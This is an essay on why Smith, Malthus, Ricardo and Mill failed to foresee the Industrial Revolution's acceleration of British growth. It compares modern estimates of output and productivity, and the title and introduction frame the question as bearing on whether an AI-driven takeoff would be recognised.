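# Why contemporaries missed the growth acceleration of the Industrial Revolution, and whether an AI takeoff would be recognised as it happened

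## What British growth looked like between 1700 and 1870

The Industrial Revolution transformed the British economy between about 1760 and 1850. Machinery, factories and coal-fired power spread through parts of industry, and growth became sustained, whereas earlier booms had always faded. Few people at the time seem to have understood what the change would become. The historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), called it "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". The episode also bears on whether people would recognise an AI takeoff as it happened. An AI takeoff is a period in which artificial intelligence speeds up technical progress or economic growth far beyond its earlier rate.

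According to Wrigley, a man in the street in the 1790s knew that there was a revolution in France, but would have been astonished to hear that later generations would see another, of greater long-term importance, in his own country. Wrigley says the same of the leading economists of the day, and adds that they dismissed the very possibility of such a transformation. Adam Smith (*The Wealth of Nations*, 1776) laid the foundations of economics, and Thomas Malthus (*An Essay on the Principle of Population*, 1798) argued that population tends to outrun food. David Ricardo (*On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, 1817) and John Stuart Mill (*Principles of Political Economy*, 1848) developed their ideas into a system. Historians call these four the classical economists. Wrigley's explanation of their pessimism starts from the fixed supply of land. They believed that every kind of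 production competed for what the land yielded.

Total output, real incomes and life expectancy all improved faster in the century and a half after 1850 than in the two centuries before, so improvement during the Industrial Revolution was slow by later standards.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, calls the premise that contemporaries were unaware of the Industrial Revolution "simply and patently false", and he quotes writers of the 1810s who marvelled at the new manufactures. But he grants it a kernel of truth, since nobody in 1815 could tell whether the progress was temporary. He also notes that Wrigley wrote in 1994 that the classical economists knew the technology of their day as well as anyone, so the two historians disagree less than Mokyr's wording suggests. Whether contemporaries missed the change depends largely on what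 there was to recognise.

### Machines, total output and output per head

A contemporary could have recognised three different things, and it is easy to run them together.

New machines and factories were the easiest changes to see, at least for people who lived near them. Marie Rowlands, a historian whom Mokyr quotes, describes how coal-fired blast furnaces reached the West Midlands from 1766, lit the night sky with flames and darkened the day with smoke, until people began to call the district the Black Country. Patents also began to rise sharply in the late 1750s. But the machinery was in a few places and a few trades, so someone in a southern farming county could miss nearly all of it. Nicholas Crafts points out in *Industrialization* (2014) that even in 1851, domestic service and distribution employed more people than textiles, metals and machine-making combined.

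Faster growth of total output is harder to notice, because measuring it requires adding up the value of everything a country produces in a year and correcting for changing prices. Total output can also grow simply because there are more workers. British population growth sped up over these decades, to about 1.4% a year in the early nineteenth century, and a country whose population is growing that fast can produce a good deal more every year while the average person gains almost nothing.

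When people say that growth changed for good, they usually mean a lasting rise in output per head, which is total output divided by population. Economists call this a change of growth regime, where a regime is a long period in which output per head grows at a roughly constant rate. An official in 1825 with perfect national accounts could have measured a faster rate and still not have known whether it would last. Wrigley thinks the more important puzzle is why growth, once it had sped up, did not come to an end, as all past experience suggested it would.

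A person could therefore be right about one of these and wrong about another. Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles*, so he had certainly noticed machines. Whether he also noticed a change of growth regime, or could have, depends a good deal on when the change happened.

### Dates

- **1769:** James Watt patents the separate condenser, which greatly reduces the coal that a steam engine burns. In the same year Richard Arkwright patents the water frame, a spinning machine.
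- **1780s:** Watt's rotary engines come into use. They turn the up-and-down stroke of the piston into circular motion, so steam can drive mill machinery as well as pumps.
- **1793–1815:** Britain is at war with France, apart from a short peace in 1802–1803. Prices rise steeply during the wars and fall after them.
- **1801:** Officials take the first census of Great Britain.
- **1815:** Parliament passes a Corn Law that restricts imports of foreign grain. It repeals the Corn Laws in 1846.
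- **1830:** The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opens. Until about this date British industry still draws more power from water than from steam.

### What historians now estimate

No one in 1800 had a figure for national output. Historians have since estimated it from farm records, tax and trade returns, wages and prices, and their estimates have changed a great deal.

The older view that growth jumped around 1800 rested largely on work that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in 1962. They estimated that national income per head (equivalent here to output per head) grew by 0.52% a year between 1760 and 1800 and by 1.61% a year from 1800 to 1830. Crafts and C. Knick Harley revised this sharply downward in the 1980s and early 1990s, and Crafts's rates for the same two periods are 0.17% and 0.52%. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*,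 explains that Deane and Cole overstated growth in the early nineteenth century because they corrected money incomes with an unsuitable price index.

Crafts estimates that industrial production grew by 0.62% a year between 1700 and 1760 and by 1.96% a year between 1760 and 1800, about three times as fast. But over the same periods, the growth of income per head fell from 0.3% to 0.17% a year.

In a 2015 book, Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors estimated output in agriculture, industry and services for every year from 1270 to 1870, for England before 1700 and for Great Britain after it. Crafts finds that their work broadly confirms his and Harley's earlier account, with even slightly slower growth in the first three decades of the nineteenth century.

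In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) extended this long series to 1913 and fitted a trend made up of segments, each with a constant growth rate. Output per head grew by 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.84% until 1707, 0.27% until 1822 (with a 95% range of 0.21% to 0.33%) and 1.03% after that (0.97% to 1.09%). Over thirty years, output per head rises by about 8% at 0.27% a year and by about 36% at 1.03%.

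Those narrow ranges depend on the method. Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, starting from the narrative in Broadberry's book, so 1822 is a reasonable but approximate date for the change. When they tried a smoothed trend that can vary from year to year, the estimates were so uncertain that no difference in trend growth between periods was statistically significant at the usual level. They prefer the segmented trend and give reasons, but the second decimal place of the estimates deserves little weight.

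Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, took a different route. They estimated productivity growth, the part of output growth that more labour, land or capital does not explain. Their main evidence is the real wage, meaning what a worker's pay will buy, and the size of the population, both of which have better records than most things over these centuries. The simplest form of their model is:

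W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the quantity of land (which is fixed), L is the number of workers, and α measures how strongly output depends on land. More workers on the same land push the wage down. If α is one half and the number of workers doubles while productivity stands still, the wage falls by about 29%. If the number doubles and the wage does not fall, productivity must have risen by about 41%. Anyone who knows wages, population and α can therefore work out productivity.

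English history before 1600 fits the model with no productivity growth at all. Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 the economy was back almost exactly where it had been in 1300. During the seventeenth century it began to leave the old path, with higher wages than before at a given population. Bouscasse and his colleagues put productivity growth at about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. (Those are rates per decade, and it is easy to misread them. Per year they come to about 0.2% and 0.5%.)

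The table puts the series side by side as annual rates.

| Series | What it measures | Up to about 1800 | After about 1800 | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole, from Mokyr | Income per head, Britain | 0.44% (1700–1760), 0.52% (1760–1800) | 1.61% (1800–1830), 1.98% (1830–1870) | A strong jump around 1800, which later work rejects |
| Crafts and Harley (Crafts's figures), from Mokyr | Income per head, Britain | 0.3% (1700–1760), 0.17% (1760–1800) | 0.52% (1800–1830), 1.98% (1830–1870) | Little growth per head until about 1830 |
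| Broadberry and co-authors, trend by Crafts and Mills | Output per head, Great Britain | 0.27% (1707–1822) | 1.03% (1822–1913) | An earlier burst of 0.84% a year in 1663–1707 |
| Crafts | Productivity, Britain | | 0.19% (1801–1830) | Far below the 1.3% of older estimates for the same years |
| Bouscasse and colleagues | Productivity, England | about 0.2% (1600–1800) | about 0.5% (1810–1860) | Growth begins in 1600, and the later rise is modest |

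The growth rates in the two productivity rows can differ from growth in output per head, because more capital per worker raises output per head and more people on the same land lowers it.

### Where the estimates disagree

Historians still disagree about when growth began. Productivity starts to rise in 1600 in one account, and output per head starts to rise in the 1660s in another. Gregory Clark, who works from incomes instead of output, finds that English incomes at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than four hundred years earlier. If he is right, there was much less growth before 1760 than the table suggests. Clark also estimates that productivity was about the same in 1850 as in 1500, whereas Bouscasse and his colleagues estimate that it was 96% higher.

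Growth estimates for the late eighteenth century are sensitive to small changes in method. Crafts estimates that total output grew by about 1% a year between 1760 and 1801, or 49% in all. Javier Cuenca, using different prices for cotton goods, estimates about 1.4% a year, or 75% in all. Crafts and Harley dispute his prices. Population grew by about 40% over the same years, so output per head rose by about 6% on Crafts's estimate and about 25% on Cuenca's. The two growth rates differ by less than half a percentage point a year, but they imply rather different experiences for people living at the time.

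The estimated size of the later rise in productivity depends heavily on how the model treats land. Steam engines burned coal, so industry could get more energy without using more fields and forests. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson therefore let α, which measures dependence on land, fall after 1760, from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. When they hold it fixed, the same evidence gives productivity growth of 16% per decade after 1800, or about 1.5% a year, three times their preferred rate. Their estimates have changed accordingly. An early draft gave 4% per decade before 1810 and 18% after. The March 2023 version gave 3% until 1760 and 6% from 1770, and the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 lowers the earlier rate to 2%. The economy was growing faster in every case, and part of the difference is a matter of labels, since reduced dependence on land counts as productivity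 growth in a simple model and as a change in the structure of the economy in a more detailed one.

The later estimates agree more on when growth accelerated than on by how much. Productivity growth picks up from about 1810, the trend in output per head from about 1822, and Crafts's income per head most clearly after 1830. The Economics Observatory, a British website where academic economists answer questions for the public, puts the take-off in productivity at about 1820, well after factories had begun to spread. Growth in total output kept rising for longer, and Crafts and Mills estimate that its trend rate peaked in 1857 at about 2.3% a year.

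Smith published his main work in 1776, Malthus in 1798 and Ricardo in 1817. On all of these estimates except the one historians have abandoned, those works appeared before output per head had clearly begun to grow faster, or at best in the first few years of the change. Until then, population growth had absorbed most of the extra output. Only Mill, in 1848, published after a generation of faster growth.

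## What Adam Smith saw of growth and machines

Adam Smith thought that Britain was growing richer and had been for centuries. He published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, four years after Richard Arkwright's first large cotton mill began work, and revised it until the fifth edition of 1789, the year before he died. In 1904 the economist Edwin Cannan edited that last text and noted where the earlier editions differed, so readers can check what Smith changed while the factories were spreading.

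### Growth too slow to feel

In Book II, chapter 3 of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith argues that to judge whether a country is getting richer, one has to compare it at two dates some way apart, because the improvement over a few years is too gradual to notice. People do notice when a particular trade or district shrinks, which can happen even while the country as a whole is doing well, and they then suspect that the whole country is in decline.

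His example was England. He was sure that it produced much more each year than it had at the restoration of Charles II in 1660, and he believed that few people doubted it. Yet since that date, five years had seldom passed without some book or pamphlet that claimed to prove the opposite: the nation's wealth was falling fast, the country was losing its people, and farming, manufactures and trade were all in ruins. Smith put some of this down to party politics. But many of the pamphleteers, he wrote, were "very candid and very intelligent people" who believed what they said. (The argument about depopulation went on for decades, because nobody had a census to settle it.)

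Modern estimates fit Smith's account rather well. Crafts and Mills estimate that output per head grew by 0.27% a year in his lifetime. At that rate it rises by about 1.4% in five years, which one bad harvest could easily hide, and by about 31% in a century. Their rates from 1663 to 1776, chained together, give a rise of roughly three quarters. So on their figures Smith was right that output had grown since the Restoration, and that nobody could have felt the change from one year to the next.

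Smith also thought England was richer in 1660 than at the accession of Elizabeth a century before, richer then than at the end of the Wars of the Roses, and so on back through the Norman Conquest to Julius Caesar. He had no figures for these earlier comparisons, and later work does not support all of them. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson find no productivity growth in England before 1600. Smith saw the years since the Restoration as the latest and happiest part of a very long rise in wealth, which had continued through plague, fire, rebellions and four expensive wars with France.

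He even thought that growth was speeding up. In the chapter *Of the Profits of Stock* (reprinted by AdamSmithWorks), he writes that the country's wealth and revenue had advanced continually since Henry VIII, and seemed "to have been going on faster and faster". His evidence was the fall in interest rates. Smith believed that interest moves with profits, and that profits fall as capital accumulates because more merchants compete in the same trades. The legal maximum rate had fallen from 10% under Henry VIII to 8%, then 6%, and then 5% under Queen Anne. Before the Seven Years' War the government could borrow at 3%. He concluded that capital must have been growing throughout.

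This can't be read as an early sighting of the Industrial Revolution, because Smith's acceleration begins more than two centuries too early and has no break in it. He inferred it from interest rates, which were lower still in Holland, a country with no factories of the new kind. It also doesn't match the estimates for output per head, whose trend growth was slower after 1707 than in the half-century before, although Smith was writing about the nation's total wealth.

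The theory gave Smith another reason why people saw decline. Merchants judge the state of trade by their own profits, so if profits fall as a country prospers, they will complain that trade is decaying while it is growing. Smith thought Dutch merchants were doing this.

Smith was further from the truth about population growth, which he called the most decisive mark of a country's prosperity. He reported that the population of the North American colonies doubled in twenty or twenty-five years, whereas nobody supposed that Britain's could double in less than five hundred. Doubling in five hundred years is growth of about 0.14% a year. At the pace historians now estimate for 1760 to 1801, Britain's population would double in about 84 years.

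### Pins, markets and thrift

*The Wealth of Nations* opens with a pin factory. In its first chapter, *Of the Division of Labor*, which Econlib reprints, ten men in a small workshop divide about eighteen operations among themselves and make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. An untrained man working alone could hardly make one pin in a day, and certainly not twenty. Smith gives three reasons for the gain: workers who do one job become quicker at it, they lose no time moving between jobs, and they tend to invent machines that help them do it.

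A workshop can only divide the work this finely if it can sell all those pins. Smith made this the title of his third chapter, *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*. A nailer who makes a thousand nails a day makes 300,000 a year, but in the remote Highlands of Scotland he could not sell even a thousand a year, so no one there could live by making nails. Transport widens the market, especially transport by water. Smith reckoned that six or eight men with a ship could carry as much between London and Edinburgh as a hundred men with fifty waggons and four hundred horses. He therefore expected industry to improve first along coasts and rivers.

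All this takes capital, because a master who splits a job into many parts needs enough money to keep a worker busy at each of them, and more if he is to buy machinery. According to Smith, capital grows only through saving. A rich man who spends his income on servants and dinners has nothing left at the end. If he saves and invests it instead, it pays workers whose product replaces their wages and yields a profit, so the same fund can employ people again every year. More capital allows more workers and a finer division of labour, which raises output and gives people more to save from. Smith expected people's ordinary wish to get on in life to keep this going, even when governments wasted a good deal of the proceeds.

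Growth of this sort can last for centuries, but its speed depends on how much people save each year and how fast trade opens new markets, and neither usually changes suddenly. So Smith had a good explanation of steady growth, but it gave him little reason to expect a lasting shift to faster growth.

### Machines

Smith thought it unnecessary to give examples of how machinery saves labour, since everybody could see that it did. He had given some in his lectures before the book, and they were of old machines. He said that two men and three horses could do more in a day with a plough than twenty men without one, and that a miller and his servant could do more with a water mill than a dozen people with hand mills.

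The book does include one well-known story about a steam engine, then called a "fire-engine". According to Smith, a boy had to open and shut the passage between the boiler and the cylinder on the first engines each time the piston moved. One boy, who wanted to play with his friends, tied a string from the handle of the valve to another part of the machine, so that the valve opened and shut without him. Smith counted this among the greatest improvements made to the engine.

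Cannan judged the story largely mythical. He thought it grew out of a misreading of a 1744 book by J. T. Desaguliers, which describes a boy called Humphry Potter who attended an engine and added a catch that raised its speed from at most ten strokes a minute to fifteen or sixteen. In 1718 the engineer Henry Beighton replaced the catches and strings with something better. So the improvement Smith described, if it happened at all, was nearly sixty years old when he published. He does not mention Watt's separate condenser of 1769.

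Smith credited some inventions to workmen, some to people who made machines for a living, and some to "philosophers or men of speculation", whose trade was to observe everything and who could therefore combine ideas from distant fields. In his lectures he had even credited the steam engine to philosophers. He adds in The Wealth of Nations that science becomes a trade like any other and divides into specialities, which increases the quantity of knowledge. This is probably as close as he comes to the idea that invention could itself be a source of growth. But it takes up only a paragraph, and when he returns to growth in Book II, he treats machines as one of the things that savings pay for.

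Smith is more informative about prices. In the part of Book I titled *Effects of the Progress of Improvement Upon the Real Price of Manufactures*, he argues that better machinery, greater skill and a better division of work reduce the labour needed for almost every manufactured article, so prices fall even when wages rise. Conversable Economist's *Adam Smith's Watch-Making Example* (2016) quotes his claim that the fall had been most remarkable in goods made from the coarser metals. He thought that a watch movement might have cost twenty pounds in the mid-seventeenth century, and that a better one now cost perhaps twenty shillings (one pound), a fall of 95%.

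The economic historians Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda tested this claim using the values of more than 3,200 stolen watches from criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London, beginning in 1685 (Econlib, 2016). Real prices fell by about 1.3% a year, or roughly 75% over a century. This estimate does not adjust for better quality, and Smith was comparing an old movement with a better new one, so he may not have been far wrong. He had found a real case of sustained technical progress, which had started well before the cotton mills.

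Smith also says that labourers could now buy better clothing, tools and furniture for less, and that potatoes cost half what they had thirty or forty years earlier. He concludes that real wages had risen during the century. He noticed that demand for labour had lately grown around Glasgow and around Carron, which had a large ironworks.

The Wealth of Nations never mentions Arkwright, the water frame or the other new spinning machines. When Smith lists the main improvements in making woollen cloth since the end of the fifteenth century, he names the spinning wheel, machines for winding yarn, and the fulling mill, which beats cloth to thicken it. A reader who knew Britain only from the book would learn that manufactures were getting steadily cheaper, but not that anyone had put spinning into a factory.

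### The "full complement of riches"

Smith thought that growth had a limit, though he set no date for it. In the AdamSmithWorks text he imagines a country with its "full complement of riches", meaning all the wealth that its soil, climate and position relative to other countries allow it to acquire. Every trade there already has as much capital as it can use, so competition drives profits down to the minimum. The population is also as large as the land can feed or the capital can employ, and workers compete for jobs until wages are barely enough to maintain their numbers. The later classical economists called this end point the stationary state, and Ricardo derived it more strictly from the scarcity of good land.

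China was Smith's main example of a country that had stopped growing. Marco Polo had visited five hundred years earlier and described its farming, industry and crowds in almost the same terms as travellers of Smith's own day, and its labourers lived in extreme poverty. Smith thought China had become as rich as its laws and institutions allowed, and that with other laws its soil and climate might have allowed it to become much richer. It admitted foreign ships to only one or two ports, and officials could plunder the poor and the owners of small capitals under the pretence of justice. Interest in China was said to be 12%, although Smith expected low profits in a country fully stocked with capital. He explained this by arguing that the oppression of the poor gave the rich a monopoly, and with it very large profits.

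Smith thought that perhaps no country had ever reached the true limit of its growth. Holland seemed to be getting close, because interest there was so low that few people could live on it and almost every man had to be in business. He did not say that England was close, and he hoped that people's efforts to better their condition would maintain England's progress "in all future times".

The limit still mattered to Smith because he thought wages depended more on how fast a country was growing than on how rich it was. Labourers earned more in New York than in London, although England was much richer. He thought life was dull for most people in a stationary country and miserable in a declining one.

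In Smith's account, soil, climate, position and laws fix the limit, and technology does not appear. Soil, climate and position hardly change, and laws change only when people decide to change them. Smith does allow that new territory or new branches of trade can raise profits again for a time. He thought this had happened after the Seven Years' War, when some of the greatest companies in London had to pay 5% to borrow, up from 4% or 4.5%. Cotton spinning was about to become a very large new branch of this kind. But Smith treats each addition as a single gain that capital will eventually use up, and he does not ask what would happen if new branches kept appearing.

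### Did Smith miss the Industrial Revolution?

Historians have disagreed for decades about whether Smith noticed the Industrial Revolution. In 1959 Richard Koebner argued that *The Wealth of Nations* contains no sign that Smith knew of one. R. M. Hartwell replied in Smith's defence. Smith's defenders argue that the book is about how nations grow through specialisation, investment and wider markets, and that much of British growth did happen this way. Charles Kindleberger, in an essay for the book's bicentenary in 1976, came closer to Koebner's view. Kennedy (2005), in *What Industrial Revolution?*, agrees that Smith showed no awareness of the change, but believes that his contemporaries showed none either. Kennedy also points out that the first signs of the new system were only just appearing in England, and that there were even fewer in Scotland.

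There was not very much to miss in 1776. Technics History's *The Steam Revolution* explains that until the 1780s steam engines did almost nothing except pump water. Those that powered machinery usually did so by lifting water to turn a wheel. Industry stayed in villages and along streams. Arkwright's mill at Cromford in Derbyshire was startling, with two hundred people, mostly women and children, working in two shifts around the clock, but it was the first large mill of its kind. Parliament did not fully lift its ban on the sale of pure cotton cloth until 1774, and in the middle of the century roughly one Briton in ten had worked in wool. Smith also wrote at least part of his chapter on wages in 1773, when the Cromford mill was a year old. Koebner is right about the text, but his point is a fairly mild criticism of the first edition.

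Smith knew Watt, but their acquaintance could not have given him a forecast of where Watt's work would lead. Watt worked in Glasgow University's instrument workshop from 1756 to 1765, a few yards, Kennedy notes, from the rooms where Smith lectured. But Smith gave up his Glasgow chair in 1764, the year before Watt thought of the separate condenser, and Kennedy says Watt himself had no notion of where his tinkering would lead. The acquaintance does suggest that Smith could have found a better story about steam engines than the one about the boy and the string.

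The fifth edition is harder to defend. By 1789 there was a steam-powered cotton factory in the centre of Manchester, and Watt's engines could turn machinery directly. Technics History reports that raw cotton imports rose from five million to thirty million pounds in weight during the 1780s. In 1781 Matthew Boulton, Watt's business partner, had already written to him that people in London, Manchester and Birmingham were "Steam Mill Mad". Yet the changes Cannan records in Smith's passage on machinery are tiny, such as "machines employed" becoming "machines made use of". Smith did update other parts of the book. He added a note that he had written his New York wage figures before the American "disturbances", and after the war he changed "present disturbances" to "late disturbances".

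This partly supports Koebner and Kindleberger. Smith was 66 in 1789 and had been a commissioner of customs in Edinburgh for more than ten years, and an author in that position may correct a date without rethinking a chapter. His silence is therefore weak evidence of what he knew. Hartwell's side is right that Smith understood much about growth, and he explained the growth Britain had already had better than the pamphleteers he was answering. The other side is right that he did not expect that growth to change in character. The trend in output per head turned upward only some thirty years after he died. If he had toured the Manchester mills in 1789, he could have described them accurately, but he would have had to guess their effect on growth.

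## Why Malthus, Ricardo and Mill expected growth to end

Smith thought growth had a limit, but he didn't say when it would be reached and was vague about what would stop it. Between 1798 and 1848 Malthus, Ricardo and Mill worked out a more exact account. In their account, Britain has a limited amount of land. As its population grows, farmers have to feed more people, so they bring poorer land into use or put more labour into the land they already farm. Either way, each extra worker adds less food than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. Food becomes more expensive, and employers have to pay higher money wages so that labourers can afford to eat. Higher wages reduce profits. Once profits are low enough, there is little reason to invest, so capital stops growing and population stops growing too.

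Malthus supplied the growing population and Ricardo worked out what it would do to profits. Mill, writing a generation later, accepted both arguments.

### Malthus on population and food

In 1798 Malthus argued that unchecked population grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in each period, while food can at best grow arithmetically, increasing by the same amount in each period. If population doubled every twenty-five years, as Smith reported of the American colonies, and the yearly food supply rose by the size of the original harvest every twenty-five years, then after a century there would be sixteen times as many people and five times as much food.

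Population can't grow far ahead of the food supply, so something has to hold it back. In 1798 Malthus expected misery and vice to do most of this. Better harvests would bring only temporary relief, since better-fed people would marry earlier and more of their children would survive, until food per head fell to its old level. A country could therefore produce more and more while most of its people were no better off.

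Malthus softened this a good deal in later editions. The fifth, of 1817, includes a book on how the evils of population growth might be removed or reduced, which opens with a chapter on "moral restraint", his name for putting off marriage until one can support a family. He did not expect too much of it, and remarked in the sixth edition of 1826 that nobody who publishes a moral code is foolish enough to imagine that people will generally follow it. But his theory now allowed for labourers to stay above bare subsistence, and there was some evidence for this. Drawing on these later writings, Wrigley argues in *The Path to Sustained Growth* that English living standards were higher than in most economies of the time because young people married later when times were hard, which kept the population a safe distance from famine.

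In his later work, Malthus was less gloomy about living conditions at the limit, but he still thought a limit existed. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, considers it one of the great ironies of intellectual history that Malthus published his essay just when and where its argument was ceasing to apply.

### Ricardo on profits

Malthus published his own account of diminishing returns in an 1815 pamphlet on rent, but Ricardo drew out the consequences most fully. In *On Profits*, the sixth chapter of his *Principles*, he works through the example of a farmer who employs ten men and has £3,000 of capital.

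Ricardo starts with the price of corn, which has to cover the cost of growing it on the worst land in use, because otherwise nobody would farm that land. He thought that the value of a thing depends on the labour needed to produce it, and he assumed that money kept a constant value. So whatever ten men grow in a year on the worst land always sells for £720. If they grow 180 quarters (a quarter is eight bushels), corn costs £4 a quarter. If the country needs more corn, and ten men on the next piece of land can grow only 170 quarters, the price rises to about £4.24.

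Ricardo assumed that each labourer eats three quarters of corn a year and spends £12 on everything else. With corn at £4 a quarter, each labourer's wage is £24 a year, or £240 for ten men. The farmer keeps the remaining £480 as profit, a return of 16% on his capital.

All this fits into one line. If q is the number of quarters that ten men can grow on the worst land in use, the price of corn is 720/q, the wage bill is 120 + 30 × 720/q, and:

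profit = 600 − 21,600/q

Ricardo lowered the yield in small steps from 180 quarters to 140, which cut profit only from 16% to a little under 15%. He then jumped to the end, where the worst land yields 36 quarters. The table applies his rules to four grades of land in bigger steps to show the whole fall in profit. The yields of 180 and 36 are his, and the two between them are illustrative.

| Worst land in use | Corn from ten men (quarters) | Price per quarter | Wages of ten men | Farmer's profit | Return on £3,000 | Rent on the best land |
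|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 180 | £4 | £240 | £480 | 16% | none |
| Good | 120 | £6 | £300 | £420 | 14% | £360 |
| Poor | 60 | £12 | £480 | £240 | 8% | £1,440 |
| Worst | 36 | £20 | £720 | £0 | 0% | £2,880 |

In the last row the labourers earn three times as much money as in the first, but it buys them the same amount of corn. Ricardo thought they would be worse off, because clothes and other goods made with farm produce would also cost more. The farmer on the best land does no better than his neighbour on the worst. He still harvests 180 quarters, now worth £3,600, but £2,880 goes to his landlord and £720 to his men, leaving him no profit. Manufacturers also lose, because they must pay the higher wages and can't charge more for goods that take no more labour to make.

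The country would never reach the last row. Ricardo pointed out that people save and invest to make a profit, so they would stop long before profits reached zero. Total profits would start shrinking even earlier. If a country has £1,000,000 of capital earning 7%, its owners receive £70,000 a year. If they add another £100,000 and the rate falls to 6%, they receive £66,000, which is £4,000 less than before despite the extra saving. Mill later stated the general rule in *The Principles of Political Economy* that production stops increasing either because people won't save enough or because the limited land no longer gives new capital a return worth the sacrifice.

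Ricardo admitted that he had picked his numbers at random to illustrate the principle. The step about wages is the easiest part of his argument to doubt. If labourers started well above subsistence, higher food prices could lower their standard of living for a while without reducing profits. Ricardo allowed for this, but he thought money wages could not stay fixed for long while the price of necessities kept rising.

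### Where technical progress enters

Ricardo knew that farming methods and machinery improve. He wrote that the fall of profits "is happily checked at repeated intervals" by better machinery for producing necessities and by discoveries in agriculture, because both reduce the labour needed to feed a worker.

In the example, suppose a country has reached the 36-quarter land when someone finds a method that doubles the yield of all land. The worst land in use now gives 72 quarters, so the price of corn falls to £10 a quarter and the wage bill to £420. Profit rises from zero to £300, or 10%. Investment and population growth resume. But more people need more corn, so farmers move on to land that would once have given 18 quarters and now gives 36. Profit is then back to zero, with a larger population than before.

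In Ricardo's theory, each improvement in farming therefore postpones the end of growth only once. Growth stops only if improvements arrive more slowly than the need for poorer land. Ricardo assumed they would, but gave no argument for it. He said that the limits to the land's productive power were laws of nature. That is true of any given method of farming, but it leaves open how fast methods can change.

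The evidence of the previous two centuries was against Ricardo. According to Wrigley, output per worker in English agriculture doubled between 1600 and 1800. The number of farm workers hardly changed while the population more than doubled, and in 1800 the country still grew most of its own food. On these figures, a quarter of corn took less labour to grow in 1800 than in 1600. But Ricardo didn't have these figures. He wrote just after a long war in which corn had been very expensive, and two years after Parliament had restricted corn imports, so he had some reason to think that food was becoming harder to get.

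Ricardo thought food imports, like improvements in farming, could slow the fall in profits. He wrote that a small fertile country that freely imports food can build up a large stock of capital without much fall in profits, because it does not have to farm its own worst land.

Ricardo's theory also leads economists to underrate the improvements Britain was making. In his account, cheaper luxuries such as silk and velvet don't raise profits, because labourers don't buy them and so wages stay the same. Cheaper necessities do raise profits, and labourers did buy cotton. But in the last row of the table, where corn costs £20, halving the price of everything else a labourer buys would cut his wage from £72 to £66 and raise the farmer's profit from zero to 2%. Even if those goods were free, profit would be only 4%. Food takes up most of a poor worker's budget, and its share grows as it gets more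 expensive. An economist who thought in these terms could watch cotton prices collapse and still conclude that the price of corn would determine whether growth continued.

### Ricardo on machinery

Ricardo did think hard about machines, mainly about their effect on jobs, which was a heated subject. Andrea Maneschi, who has written on Ricardo and machinery, describes a public that marvelled at machines while many workers feared for their livelihoods, and the Luddites destroyed machinery.

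In an 1815 essay, Ricardo wrote that nobody any longer questioned that improved machinery raises real wages. He explained why he had changed his mind in a chapter on machinery that he added to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He had assumed, he wrote, that when a machine displaced workers, the capital that used to employ them remained and would employ them at something else. He now thought that this might not happen.

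His example is a capitalist with £20,000, who produces food and other necessities. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends the other £13,000 on wages. In a normal year his workers produce goods worth £15,000. That replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 of profit, which he consumes.

In Ricardo's example, an employer sets half his men to build a machine for a year. They produce a machine worth £7,500, and the other half produce £7,500 of food and necessities. His capital is unchanged, and he takes his usual £2,000 profit. That leaves £5,500 of goods to pay workers the next year, down from £13,000, so more than half of them lose their jobs. If the machine then allows the remaining men to produce £7,500 a year, he earns the same profit as before and has no reason to mind that his total output has halved. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not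 founded on prejudice and error".

Economists from Knut Wicksell to Paul Samuelson have gone back to this chapter (Freni and Salvadori, 2019, *Ricardo on machinery*). For the present question, the limits Ricardo put on his own conclusion matter most. He said that he had imagined a machine arriving suddenly, whereas real inventions come gradually and are mostly paid for out of new savings. He also thought that cheaper goods would make it easier for capitalists to save, and that those savings would soon employ as many people as before. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then move abroad and take all the jobs with it.

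He also explained why employers adopt machines, and his explanation fits closely with his theory of profits. As population grows, food becomes more expensive and wages rise, but the price of machines does not, so employers buy more of them. American employers had much less reason to do so, because food was cheap to grow there. In Ricardo's account, mechanisation therefore results from pressure on the land, and a country could install more machines every year because it was moving towards the stationary state. He had observed the machinery correctly and had a reasonable theory of it, and that theory gave him no reason to revise his forecast.

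### Mill's stationary state

In 1848 Mill still expected growth to end, although Britain had thousands of miles of railway and output per head had been growing faster for a quarter of a century. In the chapter *Of the Stationary State*, he wrote that economists must always have seen, more or less clearly, that wealth cannot increase without bound. He thought the richest countries were always on the verge of the stationary state, and had not reached it only because "the goal itself flies before us". He believed they would reach it very soon if methods of production stopped improving and capital stopped flowing from them to thinly farmed parts of the world.

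This is Ricardo's theory with more weight on the delays. Mill also extended diminishing returns to industry. In a passage Wrigley quotes, Mill argues that all the materials of manufacture come from the land, so as population grows, increasing the supply of materials, like increasing the supply of food, must take a more than proportionate increase in labour.

Unlike the others, Mill welcomed the end of growth. Earlier economists had shared Smith's low opinion of life in a country that stopped growing. Mill replied that wages depend on whether people limit their numbers. He thought labourers determined to keep their standard of living could do so without growth, and probably more easily, because they would see that a new worker could get a job only by replacing an old one.

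Mill also argued that most people would be better off once growth ended. He disliked a society in which everyone struggled to get ahead of everyone else. He thought the most advanced countries already produced enough and needed a better distribution of wealth, which they might get by restricting births and limiting how much anyone could inherit. He did not want to see every acre farmed and every wild flower treated as a weed, and he hoped people would choose to end growth long before they had to. Knowledge, morals, the art of living and inventions could all keep improving, and people would use the inventions to work less.

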